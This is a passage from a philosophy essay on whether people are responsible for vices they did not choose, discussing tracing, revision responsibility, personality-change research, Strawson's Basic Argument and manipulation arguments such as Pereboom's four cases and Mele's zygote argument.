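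In their main reply, Fischer and Tognazzini grant that Jeff could not help himself, but argue that he did not need to foresee the result precisely. At fifteen he could not have known that he would dismiss those employees on that day, or even that he would dismiss anyone, but he could have known that if he became a jerk he would treat some people badly. They think this is enough, just as someone who chooses to get drunk is responsible for what he does that night without having known the details in advance. Foreseeing a risk can also be enough. In another of Vargas's cases, a man comes home after a few beers, throws his niece into the air as he always does, and drops her. He could have foreseen that he might drop her, though not that he would do so this time.

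Vargas had considered a version of the story in which Jeff thought he was becoming "cool" and did not see what was bad about it. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that the label makes no difference, because he should still have expected that acting that way would hurt people. That seems right for a boy who can see his classmates' reactions, but it would be less clear if nobody at his school ever showed that they minded.

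### Drifting into a vice

Jeff decided to become a certain kind of person, but hardly anyone acquires a vice that way. In *More Trouble with Tracing*, Shabo (2014) thinks that Fischer and Tognazzini's reply depends on Jeff's having made this decision. He offers the case of Greg, who changes schools at about twelve and, without ever deciding to, copes with his insecurity by copying the most popular boys, who sneer at those beneath them. He stops sneering by the end of school, and at work he adopts the polished manners of his superiors. But he still divides people into those who matter and those who do not, and this habit has grown into a complete inability to take an interest in the needs of those he looks down on. When his company asks him which jobs to cut, he recommends every cut he can find in the hope of a slightly larger bonus.

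Shabo goes through twelve points in Greg's life, from his first imitation of his classmates to his first job, and asks at which of them Greg should have seen the danger. Greg could have noticed at some of these points that he was being unpleasant, but Shabo argues that he could not reasonably have been expected to see at any of them that he risked becoming someone who would inflict serious hardship on others out of indifference. Even his classmates, who could easily imagine him as an obnoxious adult, would not have predicted this. Shabo still thinks Greg is to blame, because his indifference grew out of things he freely did.

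Shabo tentatively suggests a compromise. Blame in cases like drunk driving would still require foresight, but people could be to blame for a character formed by years of free conduct even if there was no particular time when they should have foreseen the result. It is hard to say why character should be an exception. Shabo mentions a driver whose new medicine has an unknown side effect, and we excuse that driver because he could not have known about it. We may be less forgiving of Greg because he was behaving badly all along and the driver was not. But someone who behaves badly in small ways is guilty of small wrongs, and it is not obvious that he is also guilty of whatever those wrongs happen to lead to.

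Mara's case falls between these two. Like Greg, she never chose to become what she is, and on the evening of her first lie she had no particular reason to think about her character at forty. If tracing has to end on that evening, it probably fails, because most people would not expect a single excuse for a single mistake to lead to a life of deceit. But unlike Greg's indifference, her dishonesty is an obvious continuation of what she was already doing. By her tenth or twentieth lie, she could see that lying was becoming easier and that she always had an excuse ready. She could have foreseen then that she would go on to deceive people who trusted her, a prediction about as general as the one Fischer and Tognazzini require of Jeff.

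So Mara's vice is best traced to a period of perhaps a year or two in her twenties, when the pattern was visible and she could still have broken it. This fits Aristotle's view that we control our actions from beginning to end but our dispositions only at the beginning, because we don't notice the gradual steps by which they grow, as with an illness. If so, it is unreasonable to expect Mara to have noticed each step, though she might still have noticed that she was getting worse.

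Some philosophers think we don't need tracing. Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* answers two of them. Matt King thinks that recklessness or negligence at the earlier time fully explains the responsibility we find in these cases. Andrew Khoury argues that people are not responsible for the consequences of what they do. On either view, we could blame the young Mara for being careless with the truth, but the dishonesty that resulted would not add to her guilt. One advantage is that two equally careless people are equally guilty, even if one happens to meet an honest friend who puts a stop to it. But this also means giving up Aristotle's conclusion, since Mara would be to blame for her early conduct and not for the vice. Timpe's *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2011) defends tracing and argues that Vargas's problem is much less serious once we look more closely at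 what people need to know to be responsible.

Tracing can only move responsibility from one time to another. It can explain how Mara's later dishonesty is her fault if her use of reason in her twenties was up to her, but it cannot show that her earlier use of reason was up to her.

### Acquiring a vice and failing to revise it

In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), a book about intellectual vices such as closed-mindedness, Quassim Cassam separates the question of how someone like Mara became dishonest from the question of whether she could have changed. A person has acquisition responsibility for a vice if she is responsible for acquiring it, and revision responsibility if she is responsible for not getting rid of it. Cassam thinks people are seldom responsible for acquiring their intellectual vices, because character forms in childhood. He thinks they are more often responsible for failing to revise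 them, especially when the vice is an attitude, such as not caring whether what one says is true, because attitudes can change.

The distinction helps with the colleague whose father taught him to cheat. He may be blameless for becoming deceitful at ten and still be at fault for being deceitful at thirty, if he has had twenty years to notice it and do something about it. The distinction also fills a gap in Aristotle's comparison with illness, since many sick people who cannot recover by wishing can recover with treatment. Mara at forty cannot decide to be honest by tomorrow, but she might be able to begin correcting her small lies on the day she tells them.

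However, it weakens the old argument in one respect. Premise 2 is about where the vice came from. If Mara's colleague is to blame only for keeping his deceitfulness, premise 2 is still false of him, so his father cannot use the colleague's guilt as a defence.

Cassam accepts that some people are not to blame even for failing to revise. He mentions victims of indoctrination, abuse and brainwashing who cannot change, either because the propaganda has never stopped or because the damage is too deep. Tanesini (2020), in *Blaming the intellectually vicious*, treats his view as an account both of when we may properly criticise people for their vices and of when we may blame them. She credits Heather Battaly with formulating a problem for it. Battaly is especially concerned with people formed by bad environments, who may have little control over either acquiring or losing a vice.

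A young man who grew up in a sect that punished questions and kept out books can be as closed-minded as a stubborn professor who has had every chance to learn better. If a vice has to be something its owner can revise, only the professor has a vice, which is hard to believe when both men dismiss the same evidence in the same way. The fact that people in general can revise closed-mindedness does not seem enough to make the young man responsible for his, since most people can also do something about poor eyesight, and nobody thinks that it reflects badly on them.

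The young man's closed-mindedness may be attributable to him, and reflect badly on him, without his being accountable for it, since it would be unfair to demand that he had overcome it by now. Defenders of tracing and their critics disagree about whether a bad trait can reflect on someone who has never misused reason. For accountability, at least, Battaly's cases show that revision responsibility is a matter of degree. It depends on what the person's surroundings allow, and it can increase when those surroundings change. If the young man leaves the sect and spends ten years at a university without reconsidering anything, he has much less of an excuse.

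### What heritability can show

How much a person can shape their own character is partly an empirical question, and people often turn to genetics for the answer. Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest estimate is twice the difference between the two groups' correlations on a trait. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.3, the estimate is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.4. This assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in the ways that matter for the trait.

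Vukasović and Bratko (2015), in *Heritability of Personality*, combined results from more than 100,000 people and estimated that genes account for an average of 40% of the variation in personality. The estimate was 47% from twin studies but only 22% from family and adoption studies. For antisocial behaviour, Rhee and Waldman (2002), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Antisocial Behavior*, drew on 51 twin and adoption studies. They attributed 41% of the variation to genes, 16% to surroundings siblings share, and 43% to everything else.

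A heritability of 0.4 means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in a trait among the people studied, in the conditions they lived in. It does not mean that 40 per cent of Mara's dishonesty came from her genes. One person's trait can't be divided that way, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share from its width and a share from its length. Nor does it mean that 40 per cent of the trait is fixed, since even a highly heritable trait such as short-sightedness can be corrected with glasses.

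Heritability is also a poor measure of endowment, because the estimates don't separate out a person's own use of reason. If identical twins tend to make similar choices because they have similar temperaments, the effects of those choices count as genetic. If one twin resolves to stop lying and the other does not, the difference falls under "everything else", together with accidents, different friends and measurement errors. A critic of premise 2 can fairly cite the figures as evidence that people start with unequal inclinations, but the figures cannot show that anyone's vice was part of what they started with.

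### Trials of deliberate change

Experiments in which people try to change themselves are more relevant. *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) examined 207 studies, many of them of psychotherapy, and found an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. Emotional stability changed most. Traits can therefore change within months, though many of the participants had sought help for a disorder and had not set out to improve their characters.

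*Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (Stieger and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known trial with healthy volunteers. The 1,523 adults recruited each chose a trait to increase or decrease and used a smartphone coaching app for three months. A randomly chosen control group waited a month before starting, and changed less in that time. By the end, people who wanted more of a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher on it, and people who wanted less of one rated themselves 0.58 lower. Friends, relatives and partners also reported increases, of 0.35 standard deviations, but the decreases they reported were smaller and not statistically significant. The changes were still there three months later.

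A change of half a standard deviation would move someone from the middle of the population to roughly the 69th percentile, which is noticeable but well short of a new character. The control group waited only one month, so we cannot tell from the trial how much people would have changed over three months without the app. The volunteers had also chosen their own goals and may have wanted to see progress, so their friends' ratings are better evidence. Unfortunately for the present question, that evidence was weakest for people who wanted to get rid of a trait.

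*You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson et al., 2019) tested something close to Aristotle's claim about practice. Over 15 weeks, 377 students could accept small weekly tasks, such as starting a conversation with a stranger, that matched the traits they wanted. Students who completed more tasks changed more, but merely accepting tasks had no such effect. The researchers did not randomize how many tasks each student completed, so those who completed more may have differed from the start. Still, the result is what we would expect if people form dispositions by acting rather than by wishing.

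In a later paper, *Lighten the Darkness* (2023), Hudson reported that students who worked on becoming more agreeable over about four months also came to rate themselves as less narcissistic, manipulative and callous. These traits are more closely related to vice than calmness or sociability is. But these are self-ratings, and manipulative people's reports that they have become less manipulative may be unreliable.

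In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked several hundred people how much they wanted to change each of their traits, and also asked people who knew them well. The participants were less interested in becoming more honest, fair or compassionate than in becoming less anxious or more productive, even when the researchers took into account how good they already were.

Mara at forty might well sign up for such a trial, but she would probably ask for help with her nerves rather than her honesty. If she did ask for help with her honesty, the evidence suggests she could make some progress in a few months by practising. The main obstacle is that she may never see a reason to ask, because she lies without noticing and explains away every lie she does notice. How far this excuses her depends on why she doesn't see her dishonesty. If she stopped seeing it because she ignored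 it for years, that failure is part of what we blame her for, whereas the young man from the sect never had the chance to see what was wrong.

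## The regress: whether anyone can be responsible for what they are

If Mara's dishonesty is her fault because of what she did in her twenties, then her use of reason at that time must have been up to her (premise 3). But she reasoned as she did because of what she was already like. If she was not responsible for what she was like, it is hard to see how she could be responsible for the reasoning. Chrysippus faced an early version of this problem, and Galen Strawson gave it its best-known modern form.

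### The cylinder

The Stoics held that fate governs everything. Cicero's *De Fato* ("On Fate", 44 BCE) reports their critics' argument against this. If everything has an earlier cause, so do our desires. If the cause of a desire does not lie in us, the desire is not in our power, and neither are the assent and the action that go with it. Praise, blame, honours and punishments would then be unjust.

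Chrysippus replied that causes are either "perfect and principal" or merely "auxiliary and proximate", in H. Rackham's 1942 translation. Someone who pushes a cylinder down a slope starts it moving but does not give it its capacity to roll, which comes from its round shape. Similarly, an impression prompts us to assent, but whether we do depends on our own minds. Mara's mistake at work prompted her first lie, as the push starts the cylinder. An honest colleague who had made the same mistake would have admitted it, just as a cube would have slid a little way and stopped.

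The difference between Mara and her colleague lies in them, so Mara cannot say that the situation made her lie. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius, in his second-century CE *Noctes Atticae* ("Attic Nights"), reports that Chrysippus had no patience with wrongdoers who take refuge in fate "as if in the asylum of some shrine". *Chrysippus, Cylinder, Causation and Compatibilism* (Šuster 2021) compares this view with that of the modern philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who thinks that people are responsible for what they do when they identify with their motives for doing it, however they came to have them.

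The obvious objection is that something else shaped the cylinder. Chrysippus accepted this. According to Gellius, he said that nature makes some minds well from the beginning and these easily withstand whatever fate sends, while rough and uneducated minds plunge into wrongdoing with little or no push from outside. He added that bad characters are themselves fated to do wrong. Šuster notes that Leibniz praised Chrysippus for saying that vice comes from the original constitution of some minds.

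But this is what premise 2 denies. If Mara's mind was badly shaped from the start, her dishonesty came from her endowment, and for a Stoic the nature that shaped her mind is Zeus. The idea of a mind badly shaped from the start also fits badly with the Stoic claim that the starting-points nature gives us are never perverse. So the cylinder analogy does much more to justify blaming Mara than to clear her maker.

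Cicero thought that Chrysippus never found a way out of the difficulty, and argued instead that natural causes can give people inclinations without settling what they will. He mentions Stilpo, a philosopher from Megara, whose friends wrote that he was by nature fond of drink and women but had trained himself so well that nobody ever saw a trace of either. He also mentions Zopyrus, who claimed to read people's characters from their bodies. When Zopyrus declared that Socrates was stupid and addicted to women, Alcibiades burst out laughing. Cicero says that natural causes may well produce such faults, but getting rid of them depends on will, effort and training. Unlike a cylinder, which cannot change its own shape, Stilpo could make himself sober. Still, we can ask why he made the effort when other drinkers did not.

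### Alexander's criticism

Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle, attacked the Stoic view in another work, *On Fate*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexander of Aphrodisias*, he dedicated it to the emperors Septimius Severus and Caracalla, who ruled together from 198 to 209 CE.

Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, quotes Alexander as saying that, if the Stoics are right, we act as fire heats, a stone falls and a cylinder rolls, with no power to do anything else. Alexander infers that deliberation would then be useless, because we would have to do the same thing whether we deliberated or not.

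This inference is mistaken. Chrysippus answered a similar argument, that sick people need not call a doctor because fate has settled whether they will recover. He replied that fate may have settled that they will recover because they call the doctor. Likewise, Mara's evening of excuses affected what she did afterwards, even if she was bound to make those excuses.

Hildebrandt reports that most scholars find Alexander's objections unconvincing, and she shows that he often uses words such as "contingent" in Aristotle's sense when the Stoics meant something else. She thinks he has a better argument when he says that, since we cannot know whether determinism is true, it is safer not to believe it, because the belief might give people a reason to be lazy. That may be sensible advice, but it is not evidence that determinism is false.

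Alexander also objected that the comparison treats rational and non-rational things alike. Šuster replies that this asks too much of an analogy, because Chrysippus only wanted to pick out the cause that matters for responsibility, and it is irrelevant that cylinders cannot think. But Šuster admits that the analogy offers little to anyone who is not already convinced that the inner cause is the one that matters. Alexander was not convinced, because he thought an action is up to us only if we also have the power not to do it. Kant similarly complained that freedom as Leibniz understood it was no better than that of a turnspit, which turns roasting meat by itself once someone has wound it up.

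A defender of Chrysippus can say that Mara's mind, unlike a cylinder or a turnspit, responds to reasons. If she had thought of how her colleagues would feel when they found out, she might have told the truth. This is a good answer to the complaint that the Stoics treat people like stones, but it does not explain how Mara could be responsible for having a mind that weighed the reasons so badly.

### Schopenhauer on created beings

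The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that no created being could be responsible for its mind. His essay on the freedom of the will, which won a Norwegian prize in 1839, relied on the scholastic maxim *operari sequitur esse* ("acting follows from being"). He argued that a person's character, together with the motives that circumstances supply, makes each action necessary. Whoever creates a being and gives it its character therefore also settles what it will do in any circumstances. The creator is guilty of what the being does, much as we blame the watchmaker for a watch that loses time. Only a being that existed of itself and owed its character to nobody could be guilty.

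Schopenhauer's argument goes further than Cotta's attack on the gods. Cotta blamed them for giving people reason when people were likely to misuse it. If Schopenhauer is right, a created being cannot misuse its reason in the sense that premise 2 requires, because how it uses its reason is part of what its creator gave it.

Schopenhauer thought our sense of responsibility was too strong to be an illusion, and inferred that we must be responsible for what we are, if not for each separate act. So he denied that anyone had created us. He held that a person's character is at bottom will, which exists outside time and was produced by nothing else. He was drawing on Kant's idea of a timelessly chosen disposition, and his view has the same difficulties. He also believed that character never changes, which the trials of deliberate personality change give us reason to doubt. But his argument about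 creators doesn't depend on that belief, since a creator could also give a being a character that develops.

The claim that the guilt falls back on the creator is the weaker part of the argument. A creator who could not foresee what a character would lead to, or who had nothing better to give, might not be guilty. And if the creators are human, like Mara's parents, the question of where a character came from applies to them too.

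### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson's version of the regress, which he calls the Basic Argument in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), involves no creator and works whether or not determinism is true. Its target is "true" or ultimate responsibility. If people had this kind of responsibility, it would at least make sense to say that someone could justly suffer eternal torment in hell. People can believe they have it without believing in hell. In *The Bounds of Freedom* (2002), Strawson describes it less dramatically as responsibility that could make punishment fair without any practical justification, such as deterring others.

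Slightly shortened, the argument is this.

1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are mentally.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for how you are mentally, at least in the respects that matter.
3. To be ultimately responsible for that, you must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. You could make such a choice only if you already had some principles of choice, such as preferences, values or ideals.
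5. To be ultimately responsible for the choice, you must be ultimately responsible for those principles, so you must have chosen them too, in the light of still earlier ones.
6. This series of choices has no beginning, and nobody can complete it.
7. So nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do.

Mara accepted her first excuse because she was afraid of her manager, was quick at finding reasons and cared slightly more about her standing than about the truth. To be ultimately responsible for accepting it, she would have to be ultimately responsible for having that preference. Suppose she did help to form it. At fifteen, after a lonely year at school, she resolved to make people think well of her, and succeeded. But she made that resolution because she already minded being alone more than she minded pretending. Perhaps this too came from a decision she made at nine. If we keep going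 back, we soon reach a small child with a certain temperament, certain parents and a certain home, who chose none of them. The first time she tried to change herself, she did it the way she did because of these things, which are part of her endowment.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, though he remarks that North Americans tend to exaggerate how much they can and that Europeans perhaps underestimate it. He would say that Stilpo gave up drink because he already had the wish to reform and the persistence to follow through, and that a man who went on drinking had started out with less of one or the other.

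Step 3 is stricter than it needs to be, since almost nobody consciously chooses a character, but dropping it doesn't stop the regress. If Mara shaped her character without noticing, through hundreds of small decisions, each one still depended on what she was like when she made it. Strawson gives an everyday version of the argument that begins with heredity and early experience and doesn't need this step.

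Having lived before would not make anyone responsible for what they are either. Strawson says in a footnote that reincarnation would only move the problem further back. This happens in Plato's tale of Er, where most souls choose their next lives according to the habits of their last ones.

In *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, Klemick doubts that the ability to create oneself would be any use. A self that had to choose all its values would have none to guide the choice, and no way to tell a good character from a bad one. He quotes R. E. Hobart, who observed in 1934 that if we praised a man for having given himself a fine original character, we would be crediting him with a still earlier one. Strawson could accept this, since he compares ultimate responsibility to a round square, which we understand well enough to see that nothing could be one. But if Klemick is right, people who learn that they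 did not create themselves have lost nothing they could sensibly have wanted.

### Why chance does not help

Strawson thinks Mara would not be responsible even if her past had not fixed her decision. If chance played a part in her accepting the excuse, that part merely happened, and she is no more responsible for it than for her temperament.

The libertarian Robert Kane disagrees. As Strawson reports his view, people sometimes have to choose between their duty and something else they want, and they make an effort of will whose outcome is not determined beforehand. Whichever they choose, their own character, motives and efforts explain the choice. Such choices also help to form the character they will act from later. If Mara struggled with herself on the evening of her first lie, she might have been making a choice of this kind, and we could trace her later dishonesty back to that choice without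 having to look for an earlier source.

The usual objection is that the outcome would be a matter of luck. Two women could have exactly the same past as Mara and make exactly the same efforts that evening, yet one could face the truth while the other excuses herself. Nothing about either woman would explain the difference. Strawson adds that, on Kane's own account, a person's existing character shapes her efforts. So Mara's effort depended on what she was already like, the rest was chance, and neither seems to make her ultimately responsible.

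Kane has replied that chance does not excuse people who succeed at what they were trying to do. If an angry husband brings his arm down on a glass table to break it, he is responsible if it breaks, even if it was undetermined whether it would. Kane thinks a person in a conflict like Mara's is trying to do both things at once, so whichever she does is something she was trying to do.

The example of the husband shows that chance need not take responsibility away, so it is a good answer to anyone who says that Mara's choice would be a mere accident. But we blame the husband because he struck the table, and he would be just as much to blame if the glass had been certain to break. Kane needs chance to help create a kind of responsibility that would otherwise be impossible, and the example does not show how chance could do that.

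Strawson may also have misunderstood Kane in thinking he accepts that we must have made ourselves before we can be responsible for anything we do. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, finds this reading highly dubious, because Kane denies that responsibility for a free action must always derive from an earlier one. If Hartman is right, Kane rejects step 2, at least for the choices that first form a person's character.

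Strawson also objects that nothing could show determinism to be false, so on Kane's view nobody could ever know whether anyone is responsible. That would be a problem for judges, but it doesn't show that Kane is wrong.

Other libertarians have supposed that the self stands apart from its character, considers what that character inclines it to do, and then decides freely. This would explain why someone with Stilpo's inclinations can either follow or resist them. Strawson replies that such a self must decide as it does either because of what it is like or by chance, and that the same questions then arise about the self. Some philosophers answer him by also rejecting step 2. They hold that the agent, not any event or state in her, causes the decision, and that this gives her all the control that responsibility requires, even though she did not make her own character.

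### Whether responsibility can start small

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele suggested a way for responsibility to begin without self-creation, and Hartman draws on this idea. When a child first becomes able to weigh reasons and control herself accordingly, she is very slightly responsible for what she does. As she acts this way more often, she becomes slightly responsible for the sort of person she is turning into. This makes her more responsible for what she does next, and so on until she is fully responsible.

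Suppose Mara broke a cup when she was five and hid the pieces. She had some idea why she should tell her mother, and she could have done it. We could reasonably scold her a little, but it would be absurd to resent her as we would resent an adult who did the same. Yet she did not choose the fear that made her hide the pieces, or her small ability to resist it.

Strawson's regress assumes that if Mara is responsible now, her responsibility must come from an earlier choice for which she was already responsible. Daniel Dennett has discussed a similar argument that there have never been any mammals, because every mammal has a mammal for a mother and there cannot have been infinitely many mammals. That argument fails because mammals developed gradually from animals that were not mammals.

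The mammal comparison shows that a regress of this form proves nothing by itself. But observation is our only reason to think that mammals must always come from mammals, whereas Strawson thinks he has a further reason for step 2, which is that it would be unjust to punish someone for what results entirely from things she did not choose. He could say that this applies to the five-year-old's first slight responsibility as much as to an adult's, and that later choices can't help, however many there are, if they all depend on things she did not choose.

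So Mele's suggestion will not persuade anyone who accepts step 2. For anyone who doubts step 2, the suggestion explains how responsibility could begin, and it fits the way we treat children. It also gives a more believable version of premise 3, since Mara's use of reason could have become hers gradually. At fifteen she was partly responsible for her wish to impress people, and at twenty-two she was more responsible for what she did about it. Her colleague whose father taught him to cheat had a worse start, and by the same reasoning he probably became responsible for his deceitfulness more slowly.

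### Luck in what one is like

Strawson sometimes expresses his conclusion as the claim that the way you are is, in every last detail, a matter of luck. Philosophers use the term "constitutive luck" for luck in what kind of person you are, including your temperament and early formation. Hartman accepts that everyone has constitutive luck but gives three arguments that it doesn't rule out responsibility.

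The first concerns common sense, which Strawson thinks supports step 2. He quotes Sartre, the historian E. H. Carr and John Patten, a British education minister who thought it "self-evident" that each of us chooses, while growing up, whether to be good or bad. He also reports that the argument convinces almost all his students, and that only two had rejected it in fifteen years.

Hartman answers that common sense supports both sides. He describes two citizens who pass a beggar. Both would freely help if they had been brought up well, but only one was, and he stops. We praise him more than the man who walks past, although his upbringing was luck. Similarly, if two judges would both take a bribe but only one receives an offer, we blame the one who takes it more than the other. Yet we also feel that people should not be praised or blamed for what they could not control. Strawson needs a reason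 to trust that feeling over our judgments about the citizens and judges, and Hartman says Strawson has not given one.

This seems right about Strawson's evidence, because the reactions of students hearing an argument from its author are not a good guide to what people in general believe. But the judgements on the other side may be no better. We may praise the generous citizen more because we have not thought about how he was raised, and some people would change their minds if they did. Hartman himself claims only that this argument leaves the two sets of intuitions at a stalemate.

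Hartman's second argument is that step 2 requires too much. It is common sense that we are responsible only for what we control, but it doesn't follow that we must control everything that affects what we do. If it did, as the philosopher John Martin Fischer points out, nobody would be responsible for anything unless they controlled whether the sun went out. Hartman concedes that Strawson does not require control over the sun, only responsibility for the mental states that explain the act. So the comparison does not refute step 2. Hartman still needs to show that a person can have enough control over an action without having the same control over the character behind it, and for this he relies on the picture in which responsibility starts small.

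Hartman's third argument is the best. He thinks step 2 appeals to us because we generalise from people with terrible histories. Susan Wolf's example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up at his father's side, comes to share his values, and as an adult sends people to the torture chambers on a whim. Many of us hesitate to hold him fully responsible, and we may generalise from cases like his to the conclusion that nobody is responsible for acting from a character they did not choose.

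But luck affects people differently. JoJo's upbringing damaged his ability to understand moral reasons. Mara was lucky enough to acquire that ability, which she could not have acquired by choice because she would have needed it already to choose freely. Hartman calls this responsibility-enabling luck. Other unchosen traits neither give people the ability nor take it away, and Mara's fear of embarrassment seems to be one of these. It helps explain her lie, but it did not stop her from seeing why lying was wrong.

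This explains why most people would excuse JoJo, at least partly, without excusing Mara. It also gives a reason for treating them differently that does not depend on whether either chose what they are like. But the line between the two kinds of luck is not sharp. If Mara's fear had been much worse, it might have kept her from thinking about anything else, and then it would have begun to excuse her.

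### What the argument leaves standing

Many compatibilists can agree with Strawson that nobody is ultimately responsible and ask why anyone needs to be. Šuster uses Gary Watson's example of Clara, who hears her alarm and stays in bed because she has no inclination to get up. Making her comfortable may keep her from work as effectively as chaining her to the bedpost. But only the chains would excuse her, because if she were chained, whether she got up would no longer depend on what she wanted.

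In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson agrees that people can, in an important sense, be fully responsible for what they do without being ultimately responsible for it or for what they are. He objects to compatibilists who claim too much for this kind of responsibility, which in his view cannot make punishment just without qualification. Compatibilists answer that punishing a normal adult whom nobody forced can be perfectly just. Strawson disagrees, and comments, "We may have reached the end of argument."

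The Basic Argument therefore refutes ultimate responsibility. Whether it refutes any other kind depends on whether ordinary blame requires ultimate responsibility. Strawson thinks that blame someone deserves without qualification does require it, but his main defense is that people naturally believe this, and Hartman has shown that people's beliefs are mixed. At twenty-two, Mara could understand why she should tell the truth and could have been moved by that reason. That seems enough to justify her colleagues in demanding better of her and resenting being lied to. Premise 3 is true if "up to her" means only that she had these abilities, and false if it means that the explanation of her lie ends with her.

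The old argument often depended on the second meaning. Some of its defenders believed that God justly sends the wicked to hell forever, and that punishment is just only if the wicked have the kind of responsibility that Strawson shows to be impossible.

Ordinary responsibility on Mara's part is also not enough to clear her maker. Strawson quotes a passage in which Nietzsche mocks the desire to bear the whole responsibility for one's actions and "to absolve God, the world, ancestors, chance, and society". Mara could absolve all of these only if nothing that explained her lie came from any of them. She can be responsible in the ordinary sense without meeting that condition, even if her debating coach and her maker are also partly to blame. So someone who defends premise 3 on compatibilist grounds can still blame Mara, but to clear her maker he must rely on premise 4 and show that the maker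 could not have been expected to do better.

The regress does not shift the blame to the maker either, though Schopenhauer thought it did. Mara's parents did not create themselves any more than she did, so they are not ultimately responsible for how they raised her. In 1994 Strawson left open whether God could be the cause of himself, but in later work that Hartman quotes, he denies that even God could choose his own motives in the required way. If that later view is right, God is not ultimately to blame for anything, and we would have to judge him as we judge Mara's coach, by what he knew and what he could have done about it.

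## Characters designed or implanted by someone else

Mara's debating coach let her become dishonest, but he did not want her to. Suppose someone did want it. Ines has a grudge against the firm where Mara will work, and plans to ruin it through a trusted employee who lies. Before Mara is born, Ines works out which school would make her lonely, which coach would overlook her excuses and which manager would frighten her, and makes sure Mara ends up with all three. Mara never hears of Ines. At twenty-two, Mara tells her first lie, excuses it to herself, and goes on to become the liar Ines wanted.

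Ines is easier to judge than a giver who only foresees misuse. Like Bayle's man with the silk cord, she cannot use premise 4 as a defence, because the purpose of the plan was for Mara to misuse her reason.

It is harder to say whether Ines's intention changes anything about Mara. An ordinary Mara could meet the same people by chance, with the same fears and quick wits as the designed Mara, and have the same thoughts on the evening of the first lie. If we blame one, it seems we must blame the other. Incompatibilists argue instead that we plainly should not blame the designed Mara, so we should not blame the ordinary one either if earlier causes fixed what she did. Philosophers call this a manipulation argument.

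### Pereboom's four cases

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom published the best-known manipulation argument in 1995 and has revised it several times. He asks whether people are responsible in the sense of basic desert, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains as deserving praise or blame apart from any consideration of consequences. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and earlier causes determine Plum's decision.

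1. Neuroscientists can adjust Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to reason about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, and he decides to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. They never intervene again.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to stop them.
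4. Plum is an ordinary man with an ordinary upbringing, in a world where earlier causes fix everything. These causes gave him the same selfish way of reasoning.

Pereboom gives Plum the abilities that compatibilists usually require. In a passage quoted in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada 2011), Plum has no irresistible desire to kill, and he approves of the desire he acts on. He would have chosen differently in some situations where he had less to gain, and he usually behaves morally when his selfish reasons are weak. Demetriou adds in *The Soft-line Solution* that in every case Plum meets the usual background conditions about knowledge and circumstances.

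The argument then runs as follows.

1. Plum is not responsible in case 1.
2. No difference between case 1 and case 2 could make him responsible in case 2 if he is not in case 1. The same is true of cases 2 and 3, and of cases 3 and 4.
3. So he is not responsible in case 4.
4. The best explanation is that causes beyond his control fixed his decision.
5. So if causes beyond our control fix everything we do, nobody is responsible for anything.

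Case 4 extends the argument to ordinary people by removing the people who shaped Plum's reasoning in case 3. Someone who thinks the manipulators' intentions matter will reject this step. Pereboom answers by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance, and says Plum would still not be responsible.

That seems right about case 1, since it would be just as disturbing for a machine to alter a man's reasoning while he is making up his mind. But then the interference may be what excuses Plum, and case 4 contains none. Alfred Mele made a related objection in 2005. We would excuse Plum just as readily if the neuroscientists' method left something to chance, so the fact that earlier causes fixed his decision does not seem to explain why we excuse him.

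In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff also objects to the first step. He argues that when neuroscientists manipulate Plum directly, Plum is not exercising intentional agency. If so, Plum is not acting badly under another's influence in case 1, and we can't draw any conclusion from it about case 2, where he does act. Pereboom could start from case 2 instead, but it is less obvious there that Plum is not responsible.

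### The zygote argument

In Mele's own story, from *Free Will and Luck*, nobody interferes with anyone's mind. Diana, a goddess in a universe where earlier causes fix everything, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out from the laws of nature and the state of the universe that a particular zygote, or fertilised egg, will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. She assembles that zygote inside a woman, Mary. Thirty years later, Ernie is sane, well informed and unusually self-controlled. He thinks the matter over, judges that the act that will bring about the event is the best thing to do, and does it.

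*It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* (Cova, 2022) sets out and then tests Mele's argument, which has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal human zygote comes to exist in a universe where earlier causes fix everything.
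3. So if earlier causes fix everything, nobody is free or responsible.

Premise 2 extends the argument to ordinary people. It is plausible because Ernie would have lived the same life if the same atoms had come together in Mary by chance. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) explains why such stories are harder to answer than stories about brainwashing. A compatibilist can say that brainwashers tampered with their victim's character, but Ernie had no character for Diana to tamper with.

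Mickelson objects that the argument is invalid. Even if both premises are true, they do not show that earlier causes are the reason Ernie is not responsible. Perhaps he is not responsible because he did not create himself, which is true of everyone in every universe. In that case Mele's story is a new illustration of Strawson's regress, and any answer to Strawson also answers Mele.

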